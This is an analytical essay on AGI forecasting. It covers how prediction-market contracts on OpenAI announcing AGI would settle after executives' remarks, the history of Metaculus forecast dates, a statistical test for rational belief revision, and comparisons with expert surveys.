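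To judge whether the remark moved the OpenAI contracts, it helps to know how their price would have changed without any news. A contract with a deadline should lose value as the deadline approaches and nothing happens. Octagon AI, a site that analyses Kalshi's markets, listed an OpenAI announcement before 2027 at 16%, in a text that describes a conference starting on March 16 as upcoming. About 291 days of the year were then left. If traders' estimate of the daily chance of an announcement stayed the same, the price with *d* days left should be 1 − 0.84^(d/291).

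| Date in 2026 | Exchange | Price of Yes, before 2027 | Expected from the passing of time alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 16 | Kalshi | 16% | 16% (starting point) |
| Early April | Kalshi | 15% | 15% |
| April 27 | Polymarket | 16% | 14% |
| Around May 20 | Polymarket | 11–15% | 13% |
| June 3 | Polymarket | 12% | 12% |

Prices after the podcast were about where they would have been if Huang had never spoken. Kalshi's contracts with later deadlines didn't rise either. Yes on an announcement before 2030 cost 48 cents in March and 44 in April, a difference within the bid-ask spread. No cost 57 cents in March, so anyone selling Yes then could have expected about 43.

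These snapshots can rule out a lasting reaction of more than a few points, but not a brief one. If Polymarket's price had doubled to 30% after the podcast and fallen back within days, the table would look the same. The table also combines two exchanges with slightly different rules.

A doubling from 15% to 30% would have been hard to justify. It multiplies the odds by about 2.4, so Huang's remark would have to be about 2.4 times as likely if OpenAI announces AGI in 2026 as if it doesn't. The remark could carry some information, because Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and Huang might have known something about the company's plans. Others may also find it easier to use the word once a famous executive has. But he was answering a question about start-ups and used a rival's model as his example. A trader might still have bought Yes after the podcast, hoping to sell at a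 higher price the next day to a more excited buyer.

Prices in a market this thinly traded also move without news. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* lists trades from around May 20, most of them for less than $50. Yes fell from 15 cents to 12 or 13 within about a day, during which one trader spent roughly $1,860 on No at 88 cents. That purchase may explain the whole drop. If one person can move the price by about three points on an ordinary day, a three-point move after an executive's interview is weak evidence that traders cared about the interview.

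The price of Yes on the any-company contract for before 2030 did rise, from 57 cents on March 28 to 71 cents on June 8. Huang's example may have led traders to expect looser claims from other executives, but other AI developments in those ten weeks could also have raised the price, and this market is thinly traded too.

### Brockman's "AGI era"

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3. At the press briefing, OpenAI president Greg Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to a report in The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era."

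Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of OpenAI, reports that he left it to others to decide whether Astra was AGI, but then added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." OpenAI's written material was more cautious. *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI's launch posts listed benchmark results and that its official account didn't use the term AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told CNBC a year earlier that AGI was "not a super useful term".

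Three days after the launch, Huang posted "AGI has arrived" on X, this time without hedging, and congratulated OpenAI on Astra. By the next morning the post had more than 10 million views. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) carried a headline saying that the stock market "doesn't care".

### Would Brockman's words settle a contract?

A trader could argue for either outcome on nearly every clause of Polymarket's AGI contract for OpenAI and of Kalshi's AGI contracts for OpenAI and for any company.

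| Requirement | Case for Yes | Case for No |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket: OpenAI or an official representative | The company's president was speaking at its own press briefing | He presented the claim as his personal view |
| Polymarket: "announces" | He told reporters "we're there" at a launch, and the rule doesn't ask for a formal declaration | Asked directly about a formal declaration, he didn't say yes |
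| Polymarket: has created an AGI | He was presenting an OpenAI model and said it might be the one | He was guessing how people would later look back, and an "era" is not a system |
| Polymarket: official information or a consensus of credible reporting | The briefing was official, and news outlets quoted it widely | OpenAI's launch posts didn't mention AGI, and reporters disagreed over what he had claimed |
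| Kalshi, OpenAI: verified from OpenAI | A company speaks through its executives | OpenAI published no such statement |
| Kalshi, any company: official and explicit | "We're there" means that OpenAI has reached AGI | He never said that the company had achieved, attained, reached or developed it |

No seems the better answer for all three contracts. It is clearest for the any-company contract, whose rules exclude even the term "AGI-level". Axios, one of that contract's accepted sources, reported the briefing, but there was no explicit statement about the company.

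The outcome of Polymarket's contract is the most doubtful. The rule doesn't exclude personal opinions or require any particular words, and few representatives are more official than a company's president. The strongest evidence against Yes is that when a reporter asked Brockman about a formal declaration, he talked about what the word meant instead of making one.

Huang's September post is explicit, but it doesn't meet Kalshi's rule because Huang was praising a customer's product, and the rule requires a company to announce that it has itself achieved AGI.

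### Who would decide

On Polymarket, a challenged outcome goes to a vote of UMA's token holders. According to ClearMarket, only approved ("whitelisted") proposers can submit an outcome for the AGI contract. This makes a frivolous Yes proposal less likely, but voters in a dispute would still have to decide how to interpret the rule.

The earlier dispute over Zelenskyy's suit gives some idea of how token holders might rule. They overturned an initial Yes even though several outlets had called the outfit a suit. Coverage of Brockman was more divided. Live Science reported in its headline that OpenAI claimed "we've entered the AGI era", while The Next Web wrote days after the launch that OpenAI had presented benchmarks instead of declaring AGI, and treated as open whether the company would adopt Huang's wording. Voters who followed the Zelenskyy precedent would probably rule No.

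The two sources named in the AGI contract, official information and credible reporting, have also conflicted in an earlier market. a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail*, an essay from an investment firm, describes a market on Venezuela's presidential election with more than $6 million in trading. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, but the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. The same conflict could arise over AGI if OpenAI issued a press release that every newspaper dismissed as a stunt. Polymarket's contract should still pay, because it requires only that OpenAI make the announcement, even if the claim is false.

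Settling from a single official source avoids that conflict but can produce odd results. The same essay describes a contract on when a US government shutdown would end, which was settled from a federal personnel office's website. President Trump signed the funding bill on November 12, but the office didn't update its site until the next day, so people who had bet on the 12th lost. Kalshi's OpenAI contract likewise depends on OpenAI alone, so an announcement the company made at a briefing but didn't post on its website would be awkward to verify.

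Kalshi's staff can settle a contract at its last price, as they did after Khamenei's death. During the Super Bowl halftime show in February 2026, the rapper Cardi B danced on stage, but it was unclear whether she sang. Fortune (2026) reports that Kalshi decided its rules didn't clearly cover this and paid both sides the last price before it paused trading, 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No. Polymarket's contract on the same performance initially resolved Yes, and somebody disputed it. Traders could therefore receive quite different payouts for the same bet on the two exchanges.

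If Kalshi settled a market this way after a hedged AGI claim, the payout would depend on the market's last price. A trader who expects such a ruling only needs to guess the price when trading stops, and has no reason to work out whether the claim qualifies.

Exchanges can also issue a "clarification" before a question settles, explaining how they will interpret the rules of a contract that is already trading. Mint's *How a student's surefire bet on Polymarket went to zero* describes a contract that would pay if Strategy, a company that accumulates bitcoin, sold any by May 31, 2026. On June 1 the company disclosed that it had sold some the week before. Trading was still open, and Hunter Guo, a student in London, bought thousands of Yes contracts. Polymarket then posted a note that the sale had to be made public by the end of May 31, and he lost $35,000 within seconds. Critics said the exchange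 had changed the rules of a bet after taking the money, while Polymarket said clarifications keep settlements consistent with a contract's terms and intended meaning.

A clarification of what counts as "announces" would have the same effect on an AGI contract. Its price could fall to almost nothing or jump to nearly a dollar, even with no new developments in AI that day.

### What a September price would have meant

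The latest dated prices for these contracts are from June, three months before the Astra launch, so they can't show how traders reacted to Brockman. In their articles on the launch, Siegler, The Next Web, Live Science and Tech Trenches mention no proposal to settle a contract and no clarification from either exchange. Polymarket's contract expires on December 31, 2026, and its final outcome is unconfirmed.

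It is still possible to work out what a reaction would have looked like. Polymarket's price was 12% on June 3. If traders' view of the daily chance hadn't changed, the passing of time would have brought it down to about 7% by September 3, with 119 days left. After the briefing, Yes could win in two ways: the token holders could accept what Brockman had already said, or OpenAI could make a clearer announcement before the deadline. If *r* is the chance of the first and *a* is the chance of the second given that the first fails, then

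price = r + (1 − r) × a.

With *a* at 7%, a 10% chance of a favourable ruling would more than double the contract's price, to 16 cents, even if no trader had changed their mind about AI or OpenAI's plans. A newspaper could easily have reported that increase as a surge in expectations of AGI.

Comparing Kalshi's contracts with different deadlines could help to tell the two explanations apart, because one accepted announcement would settle them all. Suppose Yes cost 7 cents in the contract for before 2027 and 44 cents in the one for before 2030. A 10% chance that Kalshi would accept Brockman's words would add about 9 cents to the first price and 6 to the second. If traders instead decided that the yearly chance of an announcement had doubled, the first price would rise by about 7 cents, to 14, and the second by 25, to 69. A jump mainly in the contract with the nearest deadline would therefore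 suggest that traders were betting on Kalshi accepting Brockman's words.

### What the Microsoft agreement changed

Brockman's comment about contracts referred to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early backer. Under their earlier deal, OpenAI shared revenue with Microsoft until OpenAI was judged to have reached AGI. The companies amended the deal on April 27, 2026. According to Tech Trenches, the payments now run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

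Before the change, OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI early. If it owed Microsoft $5 billion a year, for example, getting a declaration accepted two years sooner would have saved it $10 billion. Microsoft would have lost the same amount, so it had a strong reason to contest the claim. The definition was also demanding, at least in the 2023 version of the contract, which reportedly tied AGI to systems able to generate $100 billion in profit. Under those terms, a president who casually told reporters "we're there" might have started a very expensive legal dispute.

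The amendment removed both the reward and the risk, so its effect on the chance of an announcement is unclear. It probably made casual claims more likely and formal ones less likely, because OpenAI no longer benefits from having a claim officially accepted. That would make announcement contracts harder to settle, since an executive's loose remarks about eras are more ambiguous than a company's formal declaration. Tech Trenches notes that the briefing came 129 days after the amendment but doesn't treat the sequence as proof of motive.

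Traders didn't visibly respond to the deal. Polymarket's price fell from 16% on the day of the amendment to 12% on June 3, slightly below the 14% expected from the passing of time alone.

Other incentives to declare AGI, or to avoid declaring it, depend on who is speaking. Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term and that Brockman used it as one, though he also expects such talk to add to a growing backlash against AI. OpenAI had confirmed in June that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing, and a company about to sell shares to the public has to be careful with claims that investors could later call misleading. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, which would have made a formal declaration of AGI awkward.

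Nvidia had fewer reasons to hold back. According to The Next Web, Nvidia owned $99 billion in shares of its own customers, and Huang's post promised that OpenAI would soon have 400,000 more Nvidia chips. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. Crusoe's head had called the town "the birthplace of AGI" while the company was raising about $3 billion. Suppliers benefit from the claim without having to defend it. Their enthusiasm can't settle a contract unless they claim to have achieved AGI themselves, but it adds to the news coverage that traders see.

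None of these incentives depends much on whether Astra can do what a person can. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's GDPval, which tests economically valuable tasks across 44 occupations, comes closest to measuring that, but Tech Trenches found no GDPval result in the launch materials. Live Science reports that Astra ranked lower than OpenAI's previous model on a version of GDPval run by the firm Artificial Analysis.

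### Comparing with the capability questions

The Metaculus questions could serve as a control in the event study because they depend mainly on what AI systems can do. Huang's podcast remark came with no new model or test result, so it gave Metaculus forecasters almost no reason to change their dates. If an announcement contract had jumped that week while the Metaculus forecasts did not change, the jump would have reflected how executives talk about AGI.

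September is harder to interpret because Astra's scores, which are real evidence about capability, came out on the same day as Brockman's claim. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the puzzle benchmark on which Astra did so well, called the model meaningful progress but said it wasn't claiming that Astra was AGI. A Metaculus forecaster could reasonably have moved her date earlier because of the puzzle scores and ignored Brockman's claim. If both kinds of forecast had moved that week, the timing alone couldn't show whether the Polymarket traders were responding to the model or to the claim.

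We can't tell from the October 26 medians whether Metaculus forecasters changed their estimates in September, but the platform hadn't treated the launch as the arrival of AGI, since its question on "weakly general AI" was still open almost eight weeks later. Brockman's statement couldn't resolve that question because he didn't address its criteria, which include performance on the SAT and *Montezuma's Revenge*.

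## How forecast dates for AGI have moved

Nobody can score the AGI forecasts yet, but forecasters have been revising them for more than six years, and the revisions can already reveal some mistakes. For example, a forecaster makes a mistake if she can predict that she will soon expect AGI earlier but doesn't move her date now.

### Metaculus medians since 2020

Archived copies of the two main Metaculus questions, and people who quoted them at the time, give a partial history. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* puts the 2020 median for the "first general AI system" at 50 years away. The March 2023 dates come from Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023). The explainer *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* quotes the July 2025 medians, and the early 2026 dates come from snapshots in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* and *Metaculus AGI Question*.

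| Date of the forecast | Median for "weakly general AI" | Median for the "first general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2020 | 2032 | About 2070 |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – |
| Spring 2022 | 2036 | – |
| October 31, 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| March 24, 2023 | Mid-2025 | About 2033 |
| Unknown, before December 2024 | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | January 2032 |
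| Early 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 |
| July–August 2025 | April 2027 | 2033 |
| October–November 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 26, 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| March 15, 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | – |
| July 26, 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 26, 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Archived copies of forecast pages are easy to misdate. A copy of the Metaculus page archived in November 2025 shows a forecast of November 12, 2027 for weakly general AI. But it shows only 1,516 forecasters, fewer than the 1,554 in December 2024, so the forecast is probably at least a year older than the copy.

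The median forecast date for weakly general AI has changed direction several times, although people usually describe this history as a continuous move earlier. In July 2026 that median was slightly more than three years later than in March 2023. The median for the general system moved about 40 years earlier up to early 2025, then three years later over the next twelve months, and by October 2026 most of that three-year delay had been reversed.

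In 2025, Manifold's yearly series also shifted toward later dates. Early that year, traders put AGI before 2026 at 14%, before 2028 at 47% and before 2029 at 57%. By April the prices had fallen to 5%, 34% and 52%. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus general AI question hardly moved. Its expected year was 2036.0 in a snapshot from April 2025 and 2036.4 in one from a year later. Both snapshots show 23 traders, so the figure probably stayed stable because almost nobody was trading.

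### Why the dates fell so far by 2023

Between October 2021 and March 2023, the median forecast for weakly general AI moved from 2047 to 2025. In that time, researchers showed that language models reason better when they write out their steps, an AI solved half of the MATH problems, and OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. These advances made a large revision reasonable. GPT-4, for example, did well enough on the SAT to pass one of the question's four tests.

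From late 2020 to October 2021, the median forecast date for AGI moved later by 15 years, even though larger models kept improving throughout that period. News about AI is therefore a poor explanation for the change, and a year passing without AGI can't justify a 15-year delay either.

Turnover among forecasters may have contributed to both movements. In one month of spring 2022, when the median dropped to 2036, the number of people forecasting on the question rose from 284 to 354. Metaculus's published formula for yes-or-no questions favours newer forecasts, and would give the newest 70 of 354 almost nine tenths of the weight. If Metaculus weighted date forecasts the same way, and few existing forecasters updated that month, the newcomers could have moved the median by years without anyone changing their mind.

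The newcomers might still have been right, because in a market a new trader with good information improves the price as much as an existing trader who learns something. But people who join an AGI question in a week of exciting AI news are probably more impressed by AI than those who don't, and 80,000 Hours thinks Metaculus' AGI forecasters in general are unusually interested in AI.

Turnover can't be the whole explanation, because Sarma and colleagues found that expert surveys and models based on computing power also moved towards earlier dates. They treat the agreement between methods as stronger evidence than any single method. The methods aren't fully independent, though, because everyone involved had seen ChatGPT.

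Forecast dates can also move because forecasters change how they read the criteria. When GPT-4 came out, a commenter on Leong's post asked why anyone was still forecasting weak AGI, since Microsoft researchers had already claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in the model. Another replied that the question was only about the tests it listed. Someone who switches from the first reading to the second should move their date later, even if AI has not changed.

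This may partly explain why the median went from mid-2025 back to late 2027 while models were improving. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened when the Metaculus median was October 18, 2025. One trader there bet No because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system.

### The effect of waiting

When a year passes without AGI, a forecaster has to rule out that year. All her probability is then on later dates, so her median can move surprisingly far back even if she has learned nothing else.

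When 1,581 people had forecast, probably in early 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a 25% chance by September 1, 2025, a 50% chance by October 14, 2026 and a 75% chance by May 8, 2029. If the probability is spread evenly between these dates, about 45% of it fell before July 26, 2026, and half of the remaining 55% falls between then and February 2029. The median on July 26, 2026 should therefore have been February 2029 if forecasters had learned only that the system hadn't arrived.

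The actual median on that day was August 2028. This was nearly two years later than the median in early 2025, but about six months earlier than the passage of time alone would have made it. The six-month difference could be an artefact of assuming that probability is spread evenly, because forecasters usually put more of it just after the median than two years after. Even so, there is no sign that they had become more sceptical about AI.

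The same calculation applies to the general system, whose median moved from April 2030 to April 2033 in about a year. The quartiles of Metaculus's early 2025 forecast were October 2026 and April 2038. Waiting until February 2026 would by itself have moved the median to about October 2032, which accounts for up to two and a half of the three years. The rest could be due to slow progress in robotics or a few pessimistic newcomers.

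The median forecast changes over time only if forecasters return and update their predictions. Metaculus automatically withdraws old forecasts, but this doesn't keep the median current on the weakly general AI question. That question runs from 2020 to 2200, so a forecast can stand for 18 years.

Small moves need no explanation, because a few dozen people can move the date by months. With 1,800 forecasters and the published weights, the newest 57 forecasts hold half of the total weight. The general median moved seven months earlier between February 26 and March 15, 2026. The question had 650 comments on both days, so nobody had discussed the change there.

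### The drop in autumn 2026

Between July 26 and October 26, 2026, the median forecast date for weakly general AI moved a year earlier, and the median for the general system moved almost two years earlier. The passage of time alone would have moved both dates later, so forecasters must have learned something, changed their reading of the question, or been replaced by others.

In September, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, which scored very high on ARC-AGI-3. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that an AI also seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that month, although checking the solution could take years, and that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

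None of this directly helps much with assembling a model Ferrari, yet the forecast date for the question that requires it moved further than the date for the question without that requirement. Forecasters may expect AI that is good at research to speed up robotics, which would be a sensible reason for the shift. Or some of them may be forecasting their own idea of AGI and ignoring the robotics requirement. The medians alone can't show which explanation is right.

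### A test for rational revision

A straight line fitted to the Metaculus AGI forecasts from 2022 onwards shows the predicted date moving 16 years earlier for every year that passed. Extended forward, the line put the arrival of AGI on 31 October 2023. A good forecast shouldn't have a predictable trend like this. If a forecaster expects to believe 30% next month, she already has reason to believe 30% today, so the average of her possible future forecasts has to equal her current one.

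Even so, a price can be more likely to fall than to rise. Suppose a contract on an OpenAI announcement costs 15 cents, and there is a 2% chance of an announcement in the next month. If the announcement comes, the price rises by 85 cents. If it doesn't, the price should fall to about 13.3 cents. The price therefore has a 98% chance of falling, but the average change is zero. It is normal for the price of an AGI contract to decline steadily for a long time, and for a forecast date to keep getting later.

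Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this idea into a test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. It compares two quantities:

- Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability.
- Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.

For a rational forecaster, the expected movement in beliefs equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so one who changes her mind a lot should, on average, be getting closer to knowing the answer.

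In Augenblick and Rabin's example, a forecaster watches two coin tosses and estimates the probability that both will be heads. She starts at 25%, where uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is tails, her probability drops to zero and her movement is 1/16. If it is heads, she goes to 50% and then to either 0% or 100%, and her movement is 1/16 + 1/4, or 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so her average movement is 3/16, which equals her initial uncertainty.

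The proof is short. If the probability goes from *p* to *p′*, the squared change minus the fall in uncertainty simplifies to

(2p − 1)(p − p′).

The forecaster's expected *p′* is *p*, so the expression averages zero. When *p* is below 50%, every rise counts as too much movement and every fall as too little. The test therefore detects forecasters whose probabilities tend to drift back towards 50%.

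An AGI contract might go from 15% to 30% after an exciting launch and then fall to 13%. Its movement is 0.15² + 0.17², or 0.051, while its uncertainty falls from 0.1275 to 0.1131, a drop of 0.014. This movement is more than three times what the drop in uncertainty would justify on average, so traders seem to have overreacted to the launch.

### Why one series proves little

The two quantities are equal only on average, and movement in a single series can be far from that average even when everyone is rational. In early 2025, Polymarket traders put the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI that year at 27%, so expected movement over the life of the contract was 0.27 × 0.73, or 0.197. The contract settled No. If the price had fallen to zero in twelve equal monthly steps, movement would have been 0.006. If OpenAI had made the announcement when the price was down to 15 cents, the jump to $1 alone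 would have added 0.72.

For the contract that went from 15% to 30% to 13%, expected movement until settlement is at most 0.1275. Movement above 2.55 more than 5% of the time would push the average over that limit, so we can use this argument to rule out a rational trader with 95% confidence only if movement exceeds 2.55. Each round trip between 15% and 30% adds 0.045, so the price would have to make 57 round trips to pass that threshold.

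For a forecast that starts at 50%, the simple argument gives a cutoff of 5. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a cutoff of 2.69 is enough, and their simulations suggest that the real one is around 1.3. Even these lower cutoffs are hard to exceed. Augenblick and Rabin also show that a single series can never fail the test for moving too little.

The test becomes useful when it combines many questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found about 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one event tended to show the same pattern on others. On the betting exchange Betfair, movement in sports prices was close to the justified amount after they removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

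That noise would be a serious problem for AGI contracts. If the last traded price moves back and forth between a bid of 11.5 cents and an ask of 13 cents, each move adds only about 0.0002 to the sum of squared price changes, but a hundred of them add as much as a single jump from 15% to 30%.

### Testing the Metaculus dates

The test applies to probabilities, but Metaculus asks forecasters for a date. Augenblick and Rabin show that a series of expected dates alone can't fail the test, however much it swings, because some set of possible outcomes would make those swings normal. A ten-year revision is large if AGI must arrive within 20 years, but small if it could take 1,000.

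The equivalent rule for dates is that expected movement equals the expected fall in variance, but it is nearly useless here. In December 2024, the Metaculus forecast for the general system gave a 2.7% probability to dates after 2199. By early 2025, this had fallen to 1.7%. That small drop reduced the variance enough to justify a shift of about 16 years in the expected date.

A better approach is to choose a fixed deadline and read the probability of meeting it from each date curve. These are rough chances that the "first general AI system" arrives before 2033, again spreading the probability evenly between the quartiles:

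| Forecast made in | Median | Chance before 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | January 2032 | 52% |
| Early 2025 | April 2030 | 59% |
| February 2026 | April 2033 | 48% |
| July 2026 | October 2032 | 51% |
| October 2026 | November 2030 | 59% |

The changes look much smaller this way. A three-year delay in the median corresponds to a drop of 11 percentage points. Total movement is 0.024, three times what the 0.008 fall in uncertainty would justify, but both numbers are tiny. Augenblick and Rabin advise against using their main statistical test on data with total movement below 3, a total that would take more than a hundred series like this one to reach.

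The test also assumes a single forecaster who keeps learning. The median forecast of a changing group can move too much even if each member is perfectly rational, so a failed test wouldn't show whether forecasters had overreacted or been replaced.

### A run of surprises in one direction

Between 2020 and 2023, the median date for the general system moved about 37 years earlier in less than three years. That still looks suspicious, but it is far from proof of a mistake. Suppose the 2020 forecast implied a 10% chance of AGI before 2033, and the 2023 forecast implied 50%. A rational forecaster who starts at 10% can reach 50% at most one time in five. If she reached it more often, and the event then happened half of the time, it would happen more than 10% of the time overall. A revision this large should therefore be uncommon.

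In early 2025, Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, couldn't tell whether the faster AI progress since 2024 would continue or return to the older, slower trend, so he often forecast something in between. If the fast trend continued, this approach would produce forecasts that were too low on nearly every benchmark. Todd expected the best AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September. He was also too low on LiveCodeBench Pro. Because these misses largely share a cause, they are closer to one failure than to several, like the four AI results in the 2022 tournament.

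Forecasts sometimes move because the world has changed. In November 2026, several forecasters moved their dates after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. Lifland's median for an AI that could take over AI research went from around 2030 to 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works with him at the AI Futures Project, had given acceleration like this only about a 4% chance. Events with a 4% chance do happen, and barely reacting to one would be a worse mistake than moving a forecast by three years.

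The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the new dates were roughly right but argued that people "should have made a lot of these updates months ago", because AI companies had already described their internal pace. If he is correct, the revisions were predictable, which is the kind of error the test is designed to find. But this criticism is easy to make afterwards, and it would be more convincing from someone who had predicted in writing how far the dates would move.

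Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. AGI forecasters see weak signals, such as a launch or an executive's remark, almost every week, but strong ones only occasionally. There is therefore some reason to expect their forecast dates to move too much from week to week and adjust too slowly after a real change.

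Someone who believes AGI forecasts will keep moving earlier could test this by buying Yes on a contract with a distant deadline and selling it once other traders also expect AGI sooner. But these markets are so thinly traded that her own order might raise the price enough to remove most of the gain.

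## How AGI forecasts compare with expert surveys and bond prices

Comparing Metaculus forecasts with Kalshi prices is a weak check on their accuracy, because the forecasters and traders follow much of the same news and may share the same mistakes. Surveys can include people who never chose to bet on AI or forecast it, and bond prices depend on investors who must decide what interest to charge on a 30-year loan, whether or not they think about AI. Surveys and bond prices both suggest later dates than the markets do, although they also concern different events.

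### Two surveys with later dates

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, describes the latest round. AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Together they gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

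AI Impacts published this result in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, so respondents hadn't seen the progress of 2025 and 2026. The sample also probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. The date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used nearly the same questions as the two rounds before it, so new wording can't explain much of the 12-year shift between 2022 and 2023.

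Analysts calculated the 2042 date from respondents' answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a curve to each person's points and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement. For example, if three researchers put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 10%, 20% and 90%, the average is 40% but the median is 20%.

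The LEAP panel, whose benchmark forecasts had been too low, answered a question on AGI in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if they do, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

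| Source and date of the forecasts | What has to happen | Who answered | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2026 | One system passes four tests that are easy for a college-educated person | About 1,800 forecasters | September 2027 |
| Kalshi, June 2026 | Any company announces AGI | Traders | 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030 |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | One system passes four harder tests, including assembling a model car | About 1,900 forecasters | November 2030 |
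| Manifold, April 2026 | The same four harder tests | 23 traders | 2036.4 (a mean) |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 1,580 published researchers | 2042 |
| LEAP, April–May 2026 | AI outperforms strong professionals in every non-physical job | A panel with 60 superforecasters | 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP, April–May 2026 | The same | A panel with more than 330 experts | 2050, if before 2100 |
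| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | Published researchers | 2098 |

Even the two Manifold figures that people quote are easy to misread. The Information reported, apparently in late 2025, that Manifold traders thought AGI was equally likely to come before or after 2036. If that date came from Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question, it was a mean mistakenly reported as a median, and the actual median was probably earlier.

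### What LEAP's 2050 means

The LEAP experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which they give an 80% chance. Their forecasts therefore imply a chance of AGI by 2050 of about 0.80 × 0.50, or 40%, rather than 50%. The same calculation works for the quartiles.

| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
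| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

For the overall chance to be 50%, the conditional chance must be 62.5%, which is halfway between the last two rows. If the probability is spread evenly over the years between those rows, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. The superforecasters' figures likewise give a 40% chance by 2047.

Multiplying two medians only approximates the median of the panelists' overall chances. Suppose three panelists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 50%, 80% and 95%, and their conditional chances for 2050 are 50%, 20% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each panelist's two answers gives 25%, 16% and 86%, with a median of 25%. Finding how far LEAP's true median is from 40% would require the individual answers.

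The answer also depends on when the panel will agree that AGI has arrived. An expert who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks her colleagues will argue about it for five years should answer 2045. An earlier question of this type caused a misunderstanding, and the Forecasting Research Institute reworded the result in *Introducing LEAP* after readers pointed out that the question had asked what panelists would say rather than what would happen.

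### How much of the gap comes from definitions

Sarma and colleagues expect markets to give earlier dates than surveys because platforms need checkable criteria, which tend to be narrower and easier to meet. This is a good explanation for the 2027 date on Metaculus, but it works less well for the Metaculus question with the model car, because LEAP's definition doesn't require a robot.

Metaculus forecasters gave a 75% chance that a system would pass the four harder tests by October 2036. LEAP's experts gave about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Both groups could be right if an AI can pass a set of short tests many years before it outperforms good lawyers, engineers and accountants at nearly everything they do. But expecting such a long gap is itself a view about AI, so the difference in definitions alone does not resolve the disagreement.

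LEAP's other answers suggest that its experts expect a long gap. Their median date for an AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2030, at least 20 years before their date for AGI. They also thought AI could change the world without meeting the definition of AGI. On average, they gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture did, compared with 20% for AGI by 2039.

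The difference between the two surveys is even harder to explain by their definitions. AI Impacts asked about every task, including physical ones, and required machines to be cheaper than people. LEAP left out physical work and allowed a system to cost five times as much as a person. LEAP's event looks easier on both counts, yet its even-chance date is about 15 years later. Its requirements for a commercial product and a majority of the panel, as well as its comparison with 90th-percentile professionals, could account for a few of those years.

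Who was surveyed probably matters more. AI Impacts surveyed only AI researchers, while LEAP's experts include economists and policy specialists. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) cites another survey in which the median AI researcher expected human-level machine intelligence before 2050 and the median economist expected it after 2070, though the results depended on the wording.

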